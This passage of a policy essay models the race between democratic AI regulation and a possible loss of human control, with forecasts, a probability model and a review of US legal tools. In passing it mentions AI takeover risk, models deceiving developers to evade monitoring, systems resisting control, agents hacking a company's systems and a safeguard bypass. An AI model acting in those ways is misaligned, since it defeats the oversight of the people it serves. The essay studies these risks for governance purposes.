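The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would still leave between six and seven and a half doublings in a House term. The time horizons are less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

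Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, so recent doublings are easier to compare with one another than with the early ones.

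Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 18 or 19 months of progress. If real work followed the benchmarks with a fixed delay, governments would have about a year and a half longer to respond. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would give them more time. METR found a similar weakness in judgement when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

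But progress may be accelerating. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since that date, though METR was unsure of the cause. METR put the overall pace at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI advances at 1.9 times the old pace, it will advance as much during a two-year delay in Congress as it used to in nearly four years.

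### Forecasts of different events

A time horizon doesn't show when people would lose control. For that, there are only forecasts, and forecasters have been asking about different events.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and even the US president could not stop them. A week later, Christiano, who said he was speaking as a private citizen, told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

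In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the first year of the newly elected Congress. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

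The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts for a different milestone, a commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
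| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | None |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Near 50% within three years | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Development does not slow |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
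| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats top professionals at a competitive price | Median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 | It arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they refer to different events. An AI system could outperform most professionals and remain under human control. People could also lose control of a system that no company sold, and such a system would not meet the institute's definition.

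The later dates may be too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. But Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. Forecasters can expect these to rise too slowly and still be right that society as a whole will take decades to change. Todd notes that most of the forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment so far.

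### What others have written about democratic speed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI improves from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), most members of a panel on European AI policy expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years. They also thought governments were rather unlikely to restrict the largest models much for safety reasons.

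The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* discusses a "democracy speed gap", the fear that autocracies will put AI to use faster than democracies because they can skip parliamentary debate and judicial review. This is different from the political lag, since a democracy could close the gap by adopting AI faster without getting any better at correcting mistakes. Lazar and Pascal's *AGI and Democracy* is more relevant here. They argue that AI developers expect to build artificial general intelligence within a few years, and that if the public doesn't shape the project now, it may lose the chance to.

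However, a slow government doesn't necessarily fall further behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in AI with the time an adequate response takes. Even if responses take longer, the gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster than control. A regulator that needs two years to respond to a technology that changes every four months could keep up if each response covered the next six changes. Budgets sometimes cover several future changes in this way, but a law on AI would have to anticipate systems that its drafters had never seen.

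### A race between correction and the point of no return

A simple model can show how likely a political correction is to arrive in time. Here a *correction* means an enforced rule strong enough to keep advanced AI under control.

Suppose the point of no return arrives at a constant rate of h per year if nobody makes a correction. The average wait is then 1/h years, and the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht). Suppose also that a correction can't take effect for the first d years, where d is fixed. After that, a correction arrives at a constant rate of c per year, independently of the point of no return.

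People still have control when the delay ends with probability e^(−hd). From then on, the correction comes first with this probability:

∫₀^∞ c e^(−ct) e^(−ht) dt = c/(c + h)

Multiplying the two gives the chance that the correction wins:

P(correction first) = e^(−hd) × c/(c + h)

The delay has the same effect whether it comes before the law passes, while people are noticing the problem, or afterwards, while companies and officials prepare to apply it.

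In Gilens's data, proposals with 80% support had a 43% chance of adoption within four years, which gives a rough value for c of −ln(1 − 0.43)/4, or 0.14 a year. A d of two years is close to the 26 months between when Europe enacted its rules for general-purpose models and when it began enforcing them.

| Average time to the point of no return (1/h) | Chance that it comes within three years | Correction first, no delay | Correction first, two-year delay |
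|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 63% | 30% | 15% |
| 4.3 years | 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 10 years | 26% | 58% | 48% |
| 20 years | 14% | 74% | 67% |
| 50 years | 6% | 88% | 84% |

The second column shows the risk without a correction. The 4.3-year row matches Christiano's estimate of a nearly 50% chance of takeover within three years. That estimate suits the model because it assumes that companies take no proactive steps. His 10% estimate for the next year fits less well because it already allows for some chance that developers slow down. The point of no return could come before takeover, so the right h may be higher than the value derived from either estimate.

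The Forecasting Research Institute's dates can't provide a value for h because the institute asked about a commercial product, not control. Someone who thinks no danger could arise before such a product exists might use the bottom two rows.

### Changing the assumptions

The value of c comes from ordinary federal proposals between 1981 and 2002. The right value for AI could be lower, because AI regulation has well-funded opponents and less support, or higher, because an emergency can make Congress act faster. The next table keeps the two-year delay and changes only c.

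| Assumption about adoption | c | Correction first, 3-year average | Correction first, 20-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As slow as popular social welfare proposals | 0.09 | 11% | 59% |
| All proposals with 80% support | 0.14 | 15% | 67% |
| As fast as popular foreign and security proposals | 0.32 | 25% | 78% |
| One year on average | 1 | 39% | 86% |
| Congress passes the law today | – | 51% | 90% |

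If the average time to the point of no return is three years, even a law passed today that takes two years to implement has only about a 50% chance of taking effect in time. With California's three-month implementation lag, the original 15% chance would be about 27%.

The constant rate h is another strong assumption. It implies that as long as people still have control, their chance of losing it in the next month stays the same, although the danger presumably grows as AI improves. At the other extreme, the point of no return could come on a fixed date. If that date is three years away and there is no delay, a correction has a 34% chance of coming in time, compared with 30% in the original model. If the date is 20 years away, the chance is 94% instead of 74%, because the fixed date rules out an early disaster. A two-year delay lowers the fixed-date figures to 13% and 92%. The constant rate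 is therefore too pessimistic for someone who is confident that the danger is decades away, but it makes little difference on a short timetable.

When the date is uncertain, the correct method is to average the probabilities rather than the years. If averages of 3 and 20 years get equal weight, the probabilities with no delay are 30% and 74%, which average to 52%. Using the midpoint of 11.5 years gives 62%, which is too high because the extra years in the optimistic case raise the probability by less than the missing years in the other case lower it.

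The model also depends on the assumptions that one correction is enough, that it applies wherever dangerous AI might be built, and that public demand lasts until the correction arrives. Thermostatic feedback makes the last assumption doubtful, because voters can only react to what they know about.

### When voters can't see the strongest systems

People learn about an AI system mostly when a company releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the sources of information that follow a release, including user reports, independent research, news coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A system that a company uses only internally produces none of these. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints and discover some problems only after a failure.

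The strongest systems may well stay inside companies. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but later reporting fits this expectation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported from more than two dozen sources that human control was falling dangerously far behind AI's power. Mills also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal.

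OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. At today's pace, the time horizon of the best systems would double 1.7 times during a six-month gap between internal use and release, so voters would be judging the need for rules by systems with about a third of the best ones' time horizon. In the race model, this wait before the public can react adds half a year to d. With a three-year average and an existing two-year delay, that lowers the chance of a timely correction from 15% to 13%.

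That is a small loss if the public eventually finds out. The loss is much greater if companies never release the systems that matter, since public demand for regulation may not grow. A company's responsible decision to withhold a dangerous model could even reduce demand, and so cause the thermostat to fail, because the products people use would seem safer while the risk inside the company grew.

Some information gets out despite the secrecy. Employees talk to reporters, as they did to Mills, and METR published a heavily redacted study of progress at Anthropic. Companies also have commercial reasons to boast. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public still lack the information they need to measure these risks. Regulators could receive more detail than the public, but then the pressure to act would have to come from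 officials rather than voters.

### When a law satisfies people before it works

If people react to an AI law as soon as it passes, as Americans did to defence budgets, public demand for more regulation could fall before the law is implemented. It could also fall even if the law later turns out to be too weak.

Some current rules apply only to models trained with computing power above a certain amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A model could therefore stay below the legal threshold and still be as capable as the models legislators had in mind. The law would cover less and less of the danger while looking unchanged to voters.

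To add this to the model, suppose the first law has a 50% chance of being adequate. If it isn't, it still partly satisfies people, so a second, adequate law arrives at a rate of only c/2. With no implementation delay, the chance of a timely correction falls from 30% to 17% for a three-year average, and from 74% to 58% for a 20-year average.

Most of that loss comes from the weakness of the first law. If demand didn't fall at all, the figures would be 19% in the short case and 64% in the long one, so premature satisfaction accounts for only 2 and 6 percentage points of the loss. On a short timetable, legislators rarely have time to pass a second law, however much voters want one.

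SB 53 doesn't seem to have had this effect, but a prominent federal law would be a much better test.

### Officials, accidents and slower development

Officials may act before voters push them to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces the government response from the expert warnings of 2023 to the creation of safety institutes. By May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of these institutes. That is fast for international cooperation, but an institute that tests models can't fix the problems it finds unless somebody has the power to act on its results.

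Anticipation also doesn't justify adding much to c. Gilens counted every policy change that happened, including those that officials made to avoid losing votes, so the 43% already includes ordinary anticipation. It doesn't include restraint by the companies themselves. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though Christiano admits that his views on pausing are not widely held.

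A visible accident could matter more. Suppose warning incidents arrive at a rate of w per year, and that after one of them the rate of correction jumps from c to c′. With no implementation delay, the chance of a timely correction becomes:

[c + w × c′/(c′ + h)]/(c + w + h)

If a serious warning comes every two years on average (w = 0.5), a law follows one year later on average (c′ = 1), and the point of no return is three years away on average, then the result is 53% instead of 30%. With a two-year implementation delay, it is 27% instead of 15%. If warnings come only every ten years on average, the figures are 38% and 19%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether smaller failures come first.

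People also have to agree on what an incident means. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that an AI system resisting control could set people with conflicting goals against one another. People might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Such an incident might divide voters without producing demand for any particular rule.

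Measures that slow AI down can help even if they don't solve the problem. If people would lose control after three years on average and the delay is two years, doubling c, the rate at which Congress passes a complete measure, raises the chance of a timely correction from 15% to 23%. Halving h, the rate at which people lose control, raises it to 33%, because people are more likely to keep control both during the delay and while they wait for the law. A modest measure that slows AI down may therefore help more than getting Congress to pass a complete one faster by the same factor.

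The gain is smaller if the measure covers only some developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own work but not the others'. If a national law halves the risk from the companies it covers, and those companies account for half of h, the chance rises only to 22%. Weak security, which concerns Christiano, makes this worse, because a foreign competitor that can steal the most advanced methods could overtake the companies that slow down. He estimates that fixing security would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve, which at the current pace is up to three doublings.

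### If there is no sharp point of no return

The model assumes that people either have control or have lost it for good, which may be wrong. Kokotajlo warned that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and Stix and colleagues' scale includes losses of control that people could reverse at great expense. Christiano himself told Patel that slowing down in the middle of very rapid progress would be "very costly and painful", which suggests that slowing down would become gradually harder rather than suddenly impossible.

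Gradual loss doesn't necessarily make delay less harmful. Suppose people permanently lose a constant fraction of their remaining control, so that a share e^(−ht) is left after t years, and a correction stops the loss. The average share of control they keep is then:

e^(−hd) × c/(c + h)

The formula is the same as before, but its result is now the average share of control that people keep, instead of the chance that they keep all of it. With h at one third and no delay, that share is 30%. A correction after one year saves 72% of their control, and one after five years saves 19%.

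A late correction is more useful when people can recover some of their losses. If they can eventually win back half of whatever they lose, the average share they keep rises from 30% to 65%.

Others doubt that such a danger exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone who expects this can still see a serious risk, but the view is hard to reconcile with believing that control will probably end within a few years. If there is a 50% chance that no point of no return exists, the same arithmetic as for recovery gives a 65% chance of avoiding one with a three-year average and no delay, and a 58% chance with a two-year delay.

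## Shortening the delay between public demand and binding rules

In the solvent example, six stages separated the leak from cleaner water, and a faster vote shortened only one. AI regulation goes through similar stages, and governments can shorten some and skip others. Ballot initiatives, for instance, bypass the legislature, though Caughey and Warshaw found no evidence that policy follows opinion more closely in states that have them.

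### Powers that agencies already hold

An agency that already has the legal power to act doesn't have to wait for legislators to schedule and pass a bill. British ministers used existing powers to tighten asylum rules within months. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is now using its existing powers to investigate AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on September 30 that the investigation began in the summer of 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency sent subpoenas to both companies on October 14 and confirmed them the next day.

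Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The source also said the FTC plans to make top executives testify.

Going from opening an investigation to issuing subpoenas in a few months is quick, but subpoenas only collect evidence. Any penalty would come later, perhaps after a lawsuit. Consumer protection law also covers some dangers poorly. The FTC can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety, but this hardly applies to a model that the company uses only internally.

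The Commerce Department acted much faster on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

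The department restored access for some organisations on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and fix them, the German broadcaster DW reported.

This is about as fast as a government can act, but export law is a poor tool for preventing a loss of control. It governs who receives a technology, so the order would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally or training stronger ones. The order also may not survive a court challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that it raises legal questions about whether the government can dictate who can access AI systems.

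### Executive orders

A president can also skip Congress by issuing an executive order. President Trump signed one on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026, eleven days after Politico published a nearly identical leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). Officials had presumably been working on it for longer.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

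Trump issued a second order on September 29, together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation at the time. An executive order can be fast without responding to the public, because one person decides what it says.

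An executive order is also easy to undo. President Biden issued his order on AI on October 30, 2023, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. A company that expects a rule to disappear with the next president has little reason to spend much on compliance. An order also can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted, so it works best for telling officials to use the powers they already have.

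### Rules that a regulator can update

Congress can set a goal in law and let an agency write the detailed rules, which the agency can then change without another act of Congress. Such delegated rule-making does little to speed up the first law, but it can shorten the delay before every later correction.

LawAI, a legal think tank, explains in comments to a California working group why AI laws need a way to update their provisions. A threshold based on computing power can miss dangerous new models and keep covering older ones that turn out to be harmless. LawAI points out that the final draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 had almost no such mechanism.

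The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that official 180 days to write three sets of rules. One set would establish minimum standards for the safety plans that large developers have to publish, and the Under Secretary would have to review that set every year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

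The bill has a serious gap, however. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could bring it under the law. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, a period in which AI time horizons double nearly seven times at the current pace. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

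Regulators can also be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. The paper also examines a proposal for a federal body to test each model before release. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if the body missed its testing deadline, so an understaffed body would hardly constrain them.

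The FRONTIER Act could run into the same trouble. One critical post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill creates the Under Secretary's position in its list of definitions, and none of its nine sections is about staffing or funding the office.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this provision targets. States have so far acted faster than Congress, so the bill could lengthen the delay if the new office were slow.

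### Laws that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also pass a law before they need it and have it take effect when a specified event occurs. The slow stages then happen before the emergency. In the race model's example of warning incidents every two years, a law that followed each incident a year later gave a 53% chance of a timely correction. If the law had already been passed and took effect at once, the chance would be 66%.

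The trigger can be a measured capability. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide when a model's hacking skills are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model", but that designation only brings the model under the voluntary framework. A binding version would need tests that developers and courts accept, and AI models are improving so fast that such tests soon become too easy. Someone also has to test models that companies use only internally.

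An incident or a warning can also be the trigger. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents such as a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. These requirements would shorten the first stage, in which people notice the problem, but mainly for officials. Outside evaluators' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so voters might learn little from them.

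Each of the largest developers would have to hire one of these government-licensed evaluators. An evaluator that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from certain causes, such as help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

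That trigger is hard to meet. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To suspend the model after such a break-in, the Secretary would have to argue that the incident revealed an impending disaster, and OpenAI could reply that nobody was hurt.

### Who has to prove what

How quickly an emergency power can be used depends heavily on who has to prove the danger, and to whom. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which differs sharply from the FRONTIER Act on this point. The two bills set similar thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the draft's as a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. But under the draft,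 the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything.

| Power | Who decides | What the government has to show | When the block begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no details in the letter | On receipt |
| FRONTIER Act, up to 45 days | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | On receipt |
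| FRONTIER Act, 90 more days | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding, after a hearing if the developer asks for one | On receipt |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal court | An imminent risk, argued in detail | When the court agrees |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer applied on day 10, the decision would come by day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the initial order lapsed. The Secretary could renew a final order for 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. A court could overturn a final order if it were arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force while the court reviewed it.

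Hashim (2026) criticises Anthropic's version in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, who would not need a licence. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of not blocking it. Commerce could never set standards for what counts as safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has since promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws.

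There is still a reasonable case for involving a judge. The June order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers over a concern that the government's letter did not explain in any detail. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act tries to provide such a process by letting the government act first and justify itself within weeks. That seems better than going to court first when a danger could become irreversible, because the case might not finish in time.

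### Pauses

A temporary pause in AI development postpones the point of no return, which gives slow institutions more time but doesn't make politics any faster.

Take the race model with an average of three years to the point of no return and a two-year delay before any correction can take effect. The chance of a timely correction is 15%. If everyone stopped developing more dangerous systems for the first year, and the risk fell to zero during that time, the chance would rise to 21%:

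e^(−(2 − 1)/3) × 0.14/(0.14 + 0.33) ≈ 0.21

Cutting a year from the delay would have the same effect. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would last up to 135 days without renewal. If every developer paused for that long, the chance would rise only to about 17%, and an order that bound a single company would raise it less.

The benefit of a pause also depends on how legislators and developers respond to it. If legislators stopped work during the pause because the danger no longer seemed urgent, neither legislation nor AI development would advance, and the chance would stay at 15%. This could happen because a pause is a large increase in policy and could satisfy the public for a while. If developers made up half the lost progress as soon as the pause ended, a one-year pause would have the effect of about a six-month one, and the chance would be 18%.

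Someone also has to be able to impose a pause and check that it holds. LawAI reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development after the 2026 incidents, but each has reason to keep going if the others do. A pause in one country might also hand the lead to another, which is why LawAI discusses the calls in an essay about a deal with China.

### What haste costs

Officials who act quickly have less information. Anthropic understood the June order to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government hadn't given outsiders enough information to judge its claims.

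A hurried rule can also go further than people want. Most Americans who ask for more regulation probably don't want to lose products they use every day. If an order took policy past their preferred level, relative preference would turn negative, and the next government might repeal the sound rules along with the excessive ones.

Making rules faster usually means letting fewer people decide, which concentrates power. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that the administration's policy and its officials' statements suggested Anthropic was free to release Fable. But Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Department of War, and it supported Democratic candidates. Even if politics played no part in the order, a company in that position can't be sure of that. An official who can switch off a product without giving reasons can use the threat to win other arguments with the company.

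The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who predict that arbitrary orders will make companies delay new models and deprive the public of useful tools. For people worried about losing control, the delay could be good if companies slowed development, because everyone would have more time. But if companies kept developing and only put off the release, it could be bad, because voters would go longer without seeing the strongest systems.

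Secrecy weakens public feedback in another way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government in effect forced major models to shut down without public explanation. Voters who don't know why a model was shut down can't tell whether they want more such orders or fewer.

A bad statute is harder to get rid of than a bad order. Policies that voters decide by referendum have a half-life of about 50 years. The bias towards existing policy that delays good laws also makes mistaken ones hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out new competitors.

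### Acting early on weak evidence or late on strong

Suppose officials think there is a probability q that a type of AI system is dangerous. They can restrict it now or wait a year for evidence that will settle the question. If they act now and there is no danger, they waste F, the cost of an unnecessary rule. If they wait and the danger is real, there is a probability x that the point of no return comes during the year, at a loss of D. Leaving aside the cost of a rule that turns out to be necessary, acting now is better when:

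(1 − q) × F < q × x × D

Suppose q is 10%. If the point of no return is three years away on average, x is about 28%, and officials should act now if losing control would be more than 32 times as bad as an unnecessary rule. If it is 20 years away on average, x is about 5% and the threshold rises to about 185 times. If the rule has only an even chance of working, both thresholds double.

People who expect human extinction will think D far exceeds either figure, so under the formula they should act on almost any evidence. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because the same reasoning would justify many rules against unlikely disasters. A designer therefore also has to ask whether the proposed rule would reduce the danger, and whether it could create another, such as an official with unchecked power over a whole industry.

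F is easier to control than D. If a rule proves unnecessary, a restriction that expires after a year wastes one year's costs, while a law that stays in place for 50 years wastes 50 times as much. In the three-year case, D would have to exceed 32 years' worth of the rule's costs to justify the one-year restriction, and nearly 1,600 years' worth to justify the permanent law. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short restriction even when it can't justify a lasting one.

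The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders roughly follow this principle, since the government has to show more to keep a restriction than to start one. But 45 days may not be enough to find out whether a model is dangerous. An early restriction is much more useful if the government already has testers with access to the model, because otherwise officials may know little more when it ends than when it began.

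The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody acts. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government has to prove the danger, and a model it can't assess in time stays in use. For an irreversible danger, a designer might reverse this after a serious warning, so that a restriction stays until the developer shows the model is safe. That would protect people when the government is slow, but a harmless and useful model could stay blocked for years because nobody knows how to prove it is safe.
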